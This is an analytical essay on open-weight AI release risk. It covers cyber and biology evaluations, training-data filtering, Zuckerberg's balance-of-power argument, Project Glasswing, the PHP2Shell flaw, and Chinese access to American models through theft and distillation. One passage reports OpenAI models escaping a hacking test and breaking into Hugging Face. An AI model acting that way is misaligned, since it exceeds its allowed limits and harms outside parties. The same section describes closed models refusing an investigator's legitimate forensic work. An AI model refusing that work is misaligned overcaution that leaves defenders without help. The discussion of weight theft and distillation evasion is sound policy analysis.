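One test used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack required 32 steps, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model on cyber tasks a month earlier, averaged 11 steps. The best American closed models averaged 28.5, and the two most reliable of them completed the attack six and seven times out of ten.

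In the second test, models had to write working attacks for 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in. They tested it in a simulation that had no defenders watching and contained a deliberate path for the attacker, so real networks would often be harder to attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, while the testers had to switch off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' abilities.

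How much danger Kimi K3 adds depends on the baseline. It adds a great deal compared with a search engine, because it can work through half of a 32-step attack and no search engine can. It completes six more steps than GLM-5.2. The best closed models are much more dangerous in principle, but the public versions have safeguards and their developers can cut off a customer.

The added risk can also be measured by how much sooner an open release makes a given ability available to anyone. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. UK AISI describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Whether defenders gain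 as much from such models as attackers do is disputed.

Biology raises the same problem of timing. In 2025 Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) puts the general lag of open models behind closed ones at six to twelve months. If that held, open models would have matched those systems' abilities during 2026. This does not prove that open models can help a novice build a weapon, since the closed developers had only failed to rule it out. But those developers responded with filters and monitoring on their own servers, which nobody can impose on a downloaded copy.

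The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which independent experts wrote for governments, drew a similar distinction. It said that open models benefit research and people with few resources, but warned that nobody can recall a released model and that people can use it without being monitored.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If users can remove whatever a developer adds at the end of training, the developer can instead try not to teach the model the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, mainly at UK AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, tested this approach for biology.

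The researchers trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and filtered the training text for some of them. A program searched every document for words that often appear in research relevant to biological weapons. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two such words, between 8 and 10 per cent of the text. With the gentler filter, a second program checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

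The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did much worse on questions that stood in for weapons-related biology, and no better than chance on the more demanding version of that test. The team then tried to teach the filtered models this biology by fine-tuning them on about 300 million words and word pieces of relevant scientific text. The models held up well through 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after pre-training had typically failed within several hundred.

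The likely explanation is that most late safeguards hide knowledge without erasing it, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. A filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning, and an attacker needs good material to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues thought the extra computing would cost an attacker very little, but that collecting the material could be a real obstacle. Other researchers had spent more than $200,000 producing the harmless stand-in material and tests used in the study.

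Even if filtering keeps a model from learning a dangerous fact, the model can still use that fact when somebody supplies it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences the team tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues noted that the model may add little in such cases, since a person could have used the search tool directly. For this kind of knowledge, good filtering might bring an open model closer to passing Zuckerberg's original test. But the team's models were far weaker than commercial ones, and multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work.

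OpenAI had less success when it filtered harmful material out of gpt-oss's pre-training text and roughly halved the amount that came from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a closed model of similar general ability, whose biology text OpenAI had not cut in the same way, and found no substantial difference in biology ability. Halving the text on a subject is a much weaker step than removing nearly every document about it, so the two studies are compatible, and together they suggest that partial filtering achieves little.

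Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering works best for precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model needs much of the same knowledge to break into software as to write and repair it, and no developer would remove that knowledge from a model it hopes to sell to programmers.

In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for Kimi K3.

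With the filter, the model failed the test's tasks 19 per cent of the time, twice the 9.5 per cent expected without it. But that cancelled only about a sixth of the gain from the rest of the training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, covering hundreds of kinds of work. Some of that training, especially in coding, probably also made it better at hacking. And because Moonshot started from the finished Kimi K3, filtering the new training data could not remove anything the older model had already learned.

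Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the cut frank and unusual for a product launch. He also noted that nobody outside the company could check its numbers until it released the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November. Moonshot deserves credit for giving up some performance and publishing the figures, but they do not show that the release added little risk. The 9.5-point drop is relative to a model that Moonshot never released. K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than Kimi K3, the open model people could already download.

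### Who should have to prove what

People who think the added risk is small, or at least unproven, want evidence before governments restrict anything. They can point to the 2024 studies, which found no significant uplift over the internet, and to OpenAI's failure to make gpt-oss much more dangerous than models already available. Kapoor and colleagues add that nobody should assume closed models are safe, because their safeguards fail too. A developer also can't prove that a model will never help anyone do serious harm. If release required such proof, no one could release a model, and researchers and small companies would lose tools whose benefits are already visible.

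Critics of open release start from the fact that it is permanent. UK AISI says that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A developer that wrongly holds a model back can release it later, but it cannot undo a wrong release. The critics conclude that a developer should have to show that a powerful model is safe enough before releasing it, instead of waiting for others to show that it has done harm.

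Marginal risk can't settle this disagreement. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, count what society loses when a developer withholds a model, or cover unforeseen dangers. Their low risk rating for tools that find software flaws also depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption was reasonable in February 2024, but it needs fresh evidence after the results of 2026.

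How much proof of safety to demand before release should depend on the harm. Scams and minor break-ins happen often and do limited damage each time, so a government can watch for an increase and respond, as the Commerce Department's agency advised. With a biological attack, the first clear evidence that a model had helped could be the attack itself, when copies of the model would already have spread widely. The case for requiring proof in advance is therefore much stronger for biology than for most other misuse, even though studies so far have found that models give little extra help there.

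In practice, developers decide for themselves what counts as proof. On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a model related to the closed Muse Spark, in which its earlier tests had raised a concern about biological risk. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said it had given the new model additional safety post-training, the stage of training whose effects users can most easily undo. It also said the model met the release thresholds in its own safety framework. Meta published detailed results the same day and promised a full evaluation report soon, so outsiders could begin checking its judgement only after the weights were public.

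## Whether defenders with more computing power can check attackers

Zuckerberg argued that if an open model did help an attacker, defenders would have more computing power and could use it to stop the attack. In 2024 he made this balance-of-power claim in a few sentences, with one example, Meta's policing of its social networks. In Meta's August 2026 essay he made it the foundation of AI safety as a whole. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing.

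### What has to be true

The claim depends on four premises.

1. Everyone has similar models. An attacker with a much better model might beat a defender with more machines.
2. Defenders have more computing power than attackers. This has to be true of whoever is under attack, and not just of all defenders added together.
3. More computing power produces better defence. A defender can use it to run a model for longer or to run many copies at once, but somebody still has to turn the output into a repaired program or a working vaccine.
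4. The defence arrives in time, before the attacker has done damage that nobody can undo.

Releasing weights makes the models that people have more similar. It does little about the other three premises.

Zuckerberg expects defenders to have more computing power than attackers because they already have other advantages. People in a free society have tools they can misuse, he wrote in the essay, but the police and the military have more weapons and gather more intelligence. With AI, they would also get "significantly more intelligence from the same models" and would sometimes have more advanced models. That last point departs from the 2024 letter, where safety depended on everyone having similar models. Defenders can have a better model only if someone withholds it from attackers, as Meta does with its strongest model.

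He also described a case in which a lead in computing power would not be enough. An AI that improved itself might learn to get at least 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then outmatch everyone else while running on a fraction of the world's computers. Zuckerberg hopes several developers will reach this stage at about the same time, and that people will direct most of the world's computing power towards their own goals.

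### The lawyer and the hacker

The essay supports the claim mainly with thought experiments. In one of them, a single person has a superintelligent lawyer, which gives that person an unfair advantage in court even when they are wrong on the merits. Zuckerberg argued that if everyone had such a lawyer, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.

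This example assumes a court, where a judge applies the same rules to both sides, the defendant gets notice of the claim and time to answer it, and the loser can often appeal. It also assumes that the two lawyers are equally good. But Zuckerberg says that more computing power gets more intelligence out of the same model, and he relies on that advantage to keep criminals in check. If he is right, the richer side in a lawsuit will still have the better lawyer, which is the inequality he wants to remove.

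Zuckerberg then applied the same reasoning to hacking. He argued that one person with a cybersecurity superintelligence could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, all systems would become more secure than they are today because widely deployed AI would help to harden and update them. This would require someone to run the AI on every system, including neglected ones, and to make the repairs before an attack. Unlike opponents in court, hackers can strike without warning and before defenders have time to respond. Zuckerberg wrote that his view will be "definitively true" once AI makes most of the world's code verifiably secure, which would mean proving mathematically that the code lacks certain kinds of flaw. That may well happen, but attackers will have capable models in the meantime.

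A similar example about businesses is more about prosperity than safety. It assumes that rivals compete by making better products, and competing that way doesn't help against someone who wants to destroy things.

All these thought experiments compare one person having the technology with everyone having it. The choice in 2026 is different because several companies already sell the public closed models with filters and give selected defenders versions with fewer restrictions. The thought experiments do not show that open release is safer than that arrangement. Giving everyone the technology would also be hard. Roy Austin, formerly Meta's vice president of civil rights, pointed out that 22 per cent of Americans have no broadband at home and a third of the world's people have no internet access (Austin (2026), in *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*). Running a capable agent also costs money.

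### After the break-in at Hugging Face

Zuckerberg's one recent example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort through security alerts, detected the intrusion. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first sent its records to leading closed models through their paid interfaces to work out what the intruder had done. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part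 of that work".

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model helped the team reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. Because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, no stolen passwords or attack data went to another company.

Zuckerberg wrote in the essay that companies like Hugging Face had relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face says it used GLM-5.2 for forensic work, but does not mention the model when describing how it closed the flaws. Still, the example supports him on an important point, because the closed models' safeguards delayed the defender while the attacker was bound by no usage policy.

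The example fits the rest of Zuckerberg's argument less well. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reported that GLM-5.2 was considered on a par with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attacking models were the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that OpenAI had not released, so the defender's model was probably weaker. It was still good enough to read records, which is easier than breaking in. The defender also had far less computing power, because the attack came from OpenAI, the kind of large institution that Zuckerberg expects to keep smaller actors in check.

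OpenAI was slow to understand what had happened. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

Closed developers can also avoid locking defenders out by vetting them in advance. Todd describes in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* how Anthropic merged its programmes for security professionals into three levels of access in October 2026. Vetted teams get models with reduced safeguards. This gives defenders a tool that attackers lack, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2. But vetting helps only organisations that the developer approves, preferably before an attack begins, and they must still send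 it their records. Hugging Face advised others to have a capable model ready on their own machines, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures" on closed models.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether more computing power produces better defence. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give companies and open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of this work.

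| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went straight to maintainers without the outside review, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. It also notes that users may not install a fix as soon as a maintainer releases it.

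*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security data company VulnCheck, gives a harsher count. It found only 217 of the individual findings in Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a further 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 findings, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

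Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two counts of repairs differ because 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic, while 217 includes only those marked "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and advertised its products at the end of its analysis. The larger number is probably the better measure of repairs, but even by that count, maintainers have fixed only about one reported flaw in eight.

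Checking reports takes up maintainers' time, as the experience of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, shows. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, said in November that the project had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Someone who knew the code had to read every report to find that out. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search for flaws, in which people check each finding before they report it. Maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it has reported. The sample is small and the figure is his own, but it suggests that maintainers can act on a modest number of well-checked reports.

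More computing power has turned up far more possible flaws than maintainers can deal with. Models can also draft repairs, and the backlog may shrink as they get better at checking each other's work. For now, a human maintainer usually has to understand a change before accepting it, and more computing power at Anthropic does not give curl more maintainers.

Large companies, which own the code they are repairing and can pay engineers to do it, are doing better. An Anthropic update on Glasswing reported that Palo Alto Networks had put over five times as many fixes as usual into its latest release, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026)). The open-source figures cover a small part of the project,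 because the public ledger leaves out partners' private repairs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) counts at least 129,000 flaws verified through Glasswing.

So far, attackers seem to have exploited few of the flaws that Anthropic has found. VulnCheck found that they had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company. This supports Zuckerberg's side because it suggests that the discoveries have given attackers little they could use.

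But those 442 are only about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 flaws that VulnCheck counted across all software in 2026. The 442 also exclude attacks nobody has noticed and flaws that attackers found themselves and kept secret. And the count does not separate attackers who used open models from those who used closed ones or none, so it can't show what releasing weights contributed.

### The PHP emergency

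In October 2026 defenders had to hurry to fix a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70 per cent of websites. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but nobody fixed them because the researchers could not turn them into an attack, according to Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*. In 2026 a security firm called Calif used AI to build working attacks.

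Calif found the first of two critical flaws in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for (Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*). The flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the flaws independently some weeks later with GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which are both closed models.

PHP released its fixes on 21 October. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that monitors had seen the first attempted attacks on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. Attackers can also use a fix to find the flaw, by comparing the old code with the new. Arghire added that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. Before the fixes were ready, the cybersecurity agencies of the EU and Britain advised organisations to take systems offline,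 and some Japanese banks did so.

The mass break-ins that people had feared did not happen. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on 22 October that none had yet succeeded (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). A few days later, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported successful attacks on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

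OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, and the order of events supports that. But defenders found these flaws first because they started looking first. Calif said it used only generally available models and no special tools, and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model. Criminals with the same knowledge might have found the flaws first, if they could get past the closed models' safeguards or had an open model that was good enough. Between the first attacks and the fix, some organisations protected themselves by switching systems off, which takes no computing power. They were also lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

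The PHP case supports giving defenders a head start, which is possible only while attackers have worse models or have not thought to look. Zuckerberg now proposes a similar approach, in which developers would provide the US government with engineers and unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems early. He also accepts that the government might need "some period of advantage in using advanced systems". The proposal is sensible, but it relies on defenders temporarily having better models than attackers, whereas the 2024 claim required both sides to have similar models.

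### Biology

Zuckerberg was already unsure in 2024 whether his argument covered biological weapons, and the 2026 essay calls for "additional humility" on the subject.

In cybersecurity a defender can lose often and recover. Hugging Face lost control of some internal systems, rebuilt them and carried on. A contagious disease could spread from a single successful attack, so what matters is the chance that anyone at all gets through. If *n* attackers each have a probability *p* of success, and their attempts are independent, that chance is

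1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose defenders stop each attacker 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is then about 1 per cent with ten attackers and about 63 per cent with 1,000.

The number of people who would try therefore matters a great deal. Zuckerberg replied that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused a significant problem, perhaps because there is less money in it than in cyberattacks. That is a fair point, and it may be the best reason for optimism. But during those decades, such work took scarce skills. If models made those skills common, a few people who previously had only the motive might be able to act on it.

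Defence in biology is also slow for reasons that computers do not remove. Moderna settled on the design of its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after the company had tested it on thousands of people, and most of the world waited longer. Better AI could shorten the design stage, which was already quick. Software companies can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, but there is no comparable way to update people's immune systems.

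Zuckerberg mainly proposes controlling materials, because he expects the production and distribution of dangerous substances to be easier to regulate than the spread of knowledge. An attacker has to buy equipment and ingredients however good the model is, and companies that make DNA to order can check what customers ask for. Such controls could work well, even against someone with an open model, but they have gaps because much laboratory equipment has ordinary uses and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. They work by denying attackers materials, which has little to do with who has more computing power.

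He also wants society to develop cures faster, partly by having regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration speed up testing and approval. This would be worth doing for natural diseases alone. It would shorten the wait for a cure, but not to the days in which an infection can spread.

Zuckerberg would adjust the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. This is reasonable for risks that grow gradually, but not when the first harmful example could be a catastrophe and nobody can recall the model behind it. His essay does not make release depend on controls on materials. A better version of his proposal would put those controls in place before developers release models that could help a novice.

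### Where the claim holds

Zuckerberg's argument works best for social networks, where he took it from. Meta runs its own networks, sees what people post publicly, can remove a post everywhere at once and can tolerate missing some. Companies that repair their own software are in much the same position, and early results from Glasswing suggest that better models make them safer.

The premise that more computing power produces better defence fails for volunteer-run software, which is short of people to check and repair code. Neglected servers stay vulnerable even after a fix is available, until someone installs it. At Hugging Face, the defender had less computing power than the attacker but still did well, mostly because it noticed the attack quickly and had a model that would do the work. This is the only one of these cases where anyone is known to have relied on an open model, as the discoveries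 in PHP and Project Glasswing came from closed ones.

In biology, extra computing power can't yet produce a defence quickly enough to contain a successful attack. Models that could give a novice real help with an attack would therefore need other protection, and the balance-of-power claim is not a good reason to release their weights before that protection exists.

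## Whether closing models would have kept American AI from China

Zuckerberg separately argued that closing American models would not keep China from getting them. His letter mentions only theft as a way to do so, but a Chinese developer can also download weights that an American company has published, or distil a closed model by training another model on its answers. It can also build its own model without using an American one.

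Closing a model's weights directly blocks only downloading. The effect depends on how good a copy China could get by other routes, such as theft or distillation, and how quickly. Closing the model would achieve almost nothing if China could get something as good as the weights within weeks. If China instead got a weaker copy a year later, closing the model would have delayed its access by a year, even though some American AI had still reached China.

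Zuckerberg wrote that closing models would not work, but did not say which of these outcomes he expected. In an interview with Bloomberg that month, he doubted that the United States could stay five or ten years ahead of China, but thought a permanent lead of six to eight months was a reasonable goal. A delay of a few months would be a large part of that lead.

### What Chinese researchers did with Llama

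The best-known download is the Llama model behind ChatBIT, a military chatbot that Pomfret and Pang (2024) revealed on 1 November 2024 in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Six Chinese researchers had described it in a paper that June. They had fine-tuned the model to process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers, and they hoped to use later versions for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

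The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they measured this or say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They fine-tuned it on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of word pieces in a typical model's training. Her doubts about ChatBIT's quality were reasonable, but the comparison was a little unfair, because fine-tuning takes far less text than pre-training, and Meta had already paid for the pre-training.

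Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its rules. On 4 November, three days after the report, Meta announced that it would open Llama to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Until then, Meta's terms had kept out the American military but not the PLA's researchers, who ignored them.

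ChatBIT shows that Meta's licence could not stop military use, but it is weak evidence about frontier models, because the model underneath had 13 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. It is also unclear which Llama it was. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, which fits the first LLaMA, and The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* calls it "Llama-13B". Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA only to approved researchers, and someone leaked them online about a week later. If ChatBIT's creators used that model, they had it because restricted weights leaked, which would support Zuckerberg's argument that closing models would not keep them from China.

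Pomfret and Pang also found two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker who had used Llama 2 to work on jamming strategies for electronic warfare, and a paper on using Llama in police work. None of these projects clearly needed an American model. By the middle of 2024 Alibaba and other Chinese companies had published open models of similar size, so keeping Llama closed would probably have inconvenienced such researchers without much reducing what they could do. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it impossible to keep China "out of the cookie jar" because the best Chinese scientists worked so closely with American ones.

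Chinese companies drew on Llama too, though more on its design than on its weights. In November 2023 the startup 01.AI released Yi-34B, which used Llama's architecture, the plan for how a model's numbers are arranged and combined. 01.AI had trained the weights itself. Outside developers noticed that it had renamed some of the parts, and the company changed the names back. The same month, the company DeepSeek released DeepSeek LLM, which also followed Llama's design closely. Meta had described that design in its papers, so withholding the weights alone would not have kept it secret. In January 2025 DeepSeek used Llama's weights as well, fine-tuning two Llama models on answers from its own model, R1.

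Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, made a more serious accusation in April 2025. She told a US Senate subcommittee that the company had begun briefing Chinese officials on AI and other technologies in 2015 to help China outcompete American companies. She drew "a straight line" from those briefings to the Chinese military's use of Llama. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". It said its past interest in the Chinese market was public knowledge and that it did not operate its services in China.

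If the first part of Wynn-Williams's account is true, it is hard to believe that Meta's policy on China was ever about protecting America. Her claim of a straight line is much less convincing. She left the company in 2017, more than five years before Meta released the first LLaMA, and by 2024 nobody needed a briefing to get the weights, because anyone with an internet connection could download them.

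### Whether a model fits on a thumb drive

Zuckerberg's remark about the thumb drive is easy to check. The space a model takes up is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

405 billion × 1 byte = 405 gigabytes

Each weight usually takes two bytes, and Meta also released a compressed version that stored most weights in one byte. Either version would have fitted on a one-terabyte thumb drive, which shops were selling in 2024. Some closed models were bigger. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, put the frontier models of the time in the terabytes, so a copy would have needed several drives, which would still have fitted in a pocket.

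A thief who breaks in over a network doesn't need a drive, but the transfer takes time. At one gigabit per second, sending 810 gigabytes takes about 1.8 hours. If special hardware limited all outgoing traffic to ten megabits per second, it would take seven and a half days, long enough that somebody might notice the theft. RAND included limits of this kind among its stronger measures, though the experts it consulted disagreed about whether they would work without interfering with legitimate use.

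RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing a model's weights, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers a developer could expect to stop.

| Level | Attacks the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
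| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The requirements get much stricter further down the table. At SL3, few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers, and has eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

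Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She noted that companies do not publish their levels. If she was right, Zuckerberg's pessimism was justified, and a determined Chinese intelligence operation could probably have taken the weights of most American models.

But Zuckerberg treated security as something a company either has or lacks. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, but only a handful backed by its full resources. A developer at security level 4 (SL4) would defeat most of the standard ones, so a foreign government would have to use one of those few on a single company's model, which might be out of date within the year. Some of RAND's experts disagreed, either because they thought SL3 would be enough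 against anyone or because they thought no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states.

RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model's weights leaked while the model was among the most capable of its time. The models were the first LLaMA and one from the French company Mistral, and neither leak involved espionage. In January 2024, Mistral blamed its leak on an employee of one of its early customers.

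Evidence that a foreign government has stolen a frontier model's weights is hard to find. That is only mildly reassuring, because national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. A well-documented case of AI espionage involved secrets other than weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the chips and supercomputers Google uses to train its models.

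Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had put a great deal of effort into questioning Claude through thousands of false accounts. These companies probably didn't have Claude's weights, since with them they could have run the model on their own computers and asked it anything. A Chinese intelligence service might have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, but then the theft would have done little for China's AI industry.

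*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These methods are harder to guard than weights. A developer can lock weights in one place, but its methods are also in code, documents and researchers' heads, and an employee can give one away in conversation. The study points out that weights can reveal part of how a developer made them, so closing a model protects some of this know-how. Whether the rest leaks doesn't depend on whether the company publishes its weights.

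### Learning from a closed model's answers

Rivals can distill a closed model without stealing it, because every closed developer sells access to its model's answers. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The three developers mostly wanted to copy Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools.

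DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This produced worked examples, which are more useful for training than answers alone. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still collecting data. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

This is hard to stop partly because each account's use can look ordinary. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. The developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic had to look for the same kind of prompt recurring across hundreds of accounts.

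On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. They also wrote that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

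The advisory gives more detail than earlier accusations but little evidence that an outsider can check, and some of the detail is puzzling. NSA, CISA and FBI list 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Both came out after the period the agencies describe, and months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later updates to DeepSeek's models, but then the list doesn't explain the original R1, which startled the industry. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

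The Chinese government rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's AI to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Moonshot had already denied in July that it built Kimi K3 by distillation.

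Chinese officials seem to have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitments. The exchange appears in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

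That review shows that some of this was done openly. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and using the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

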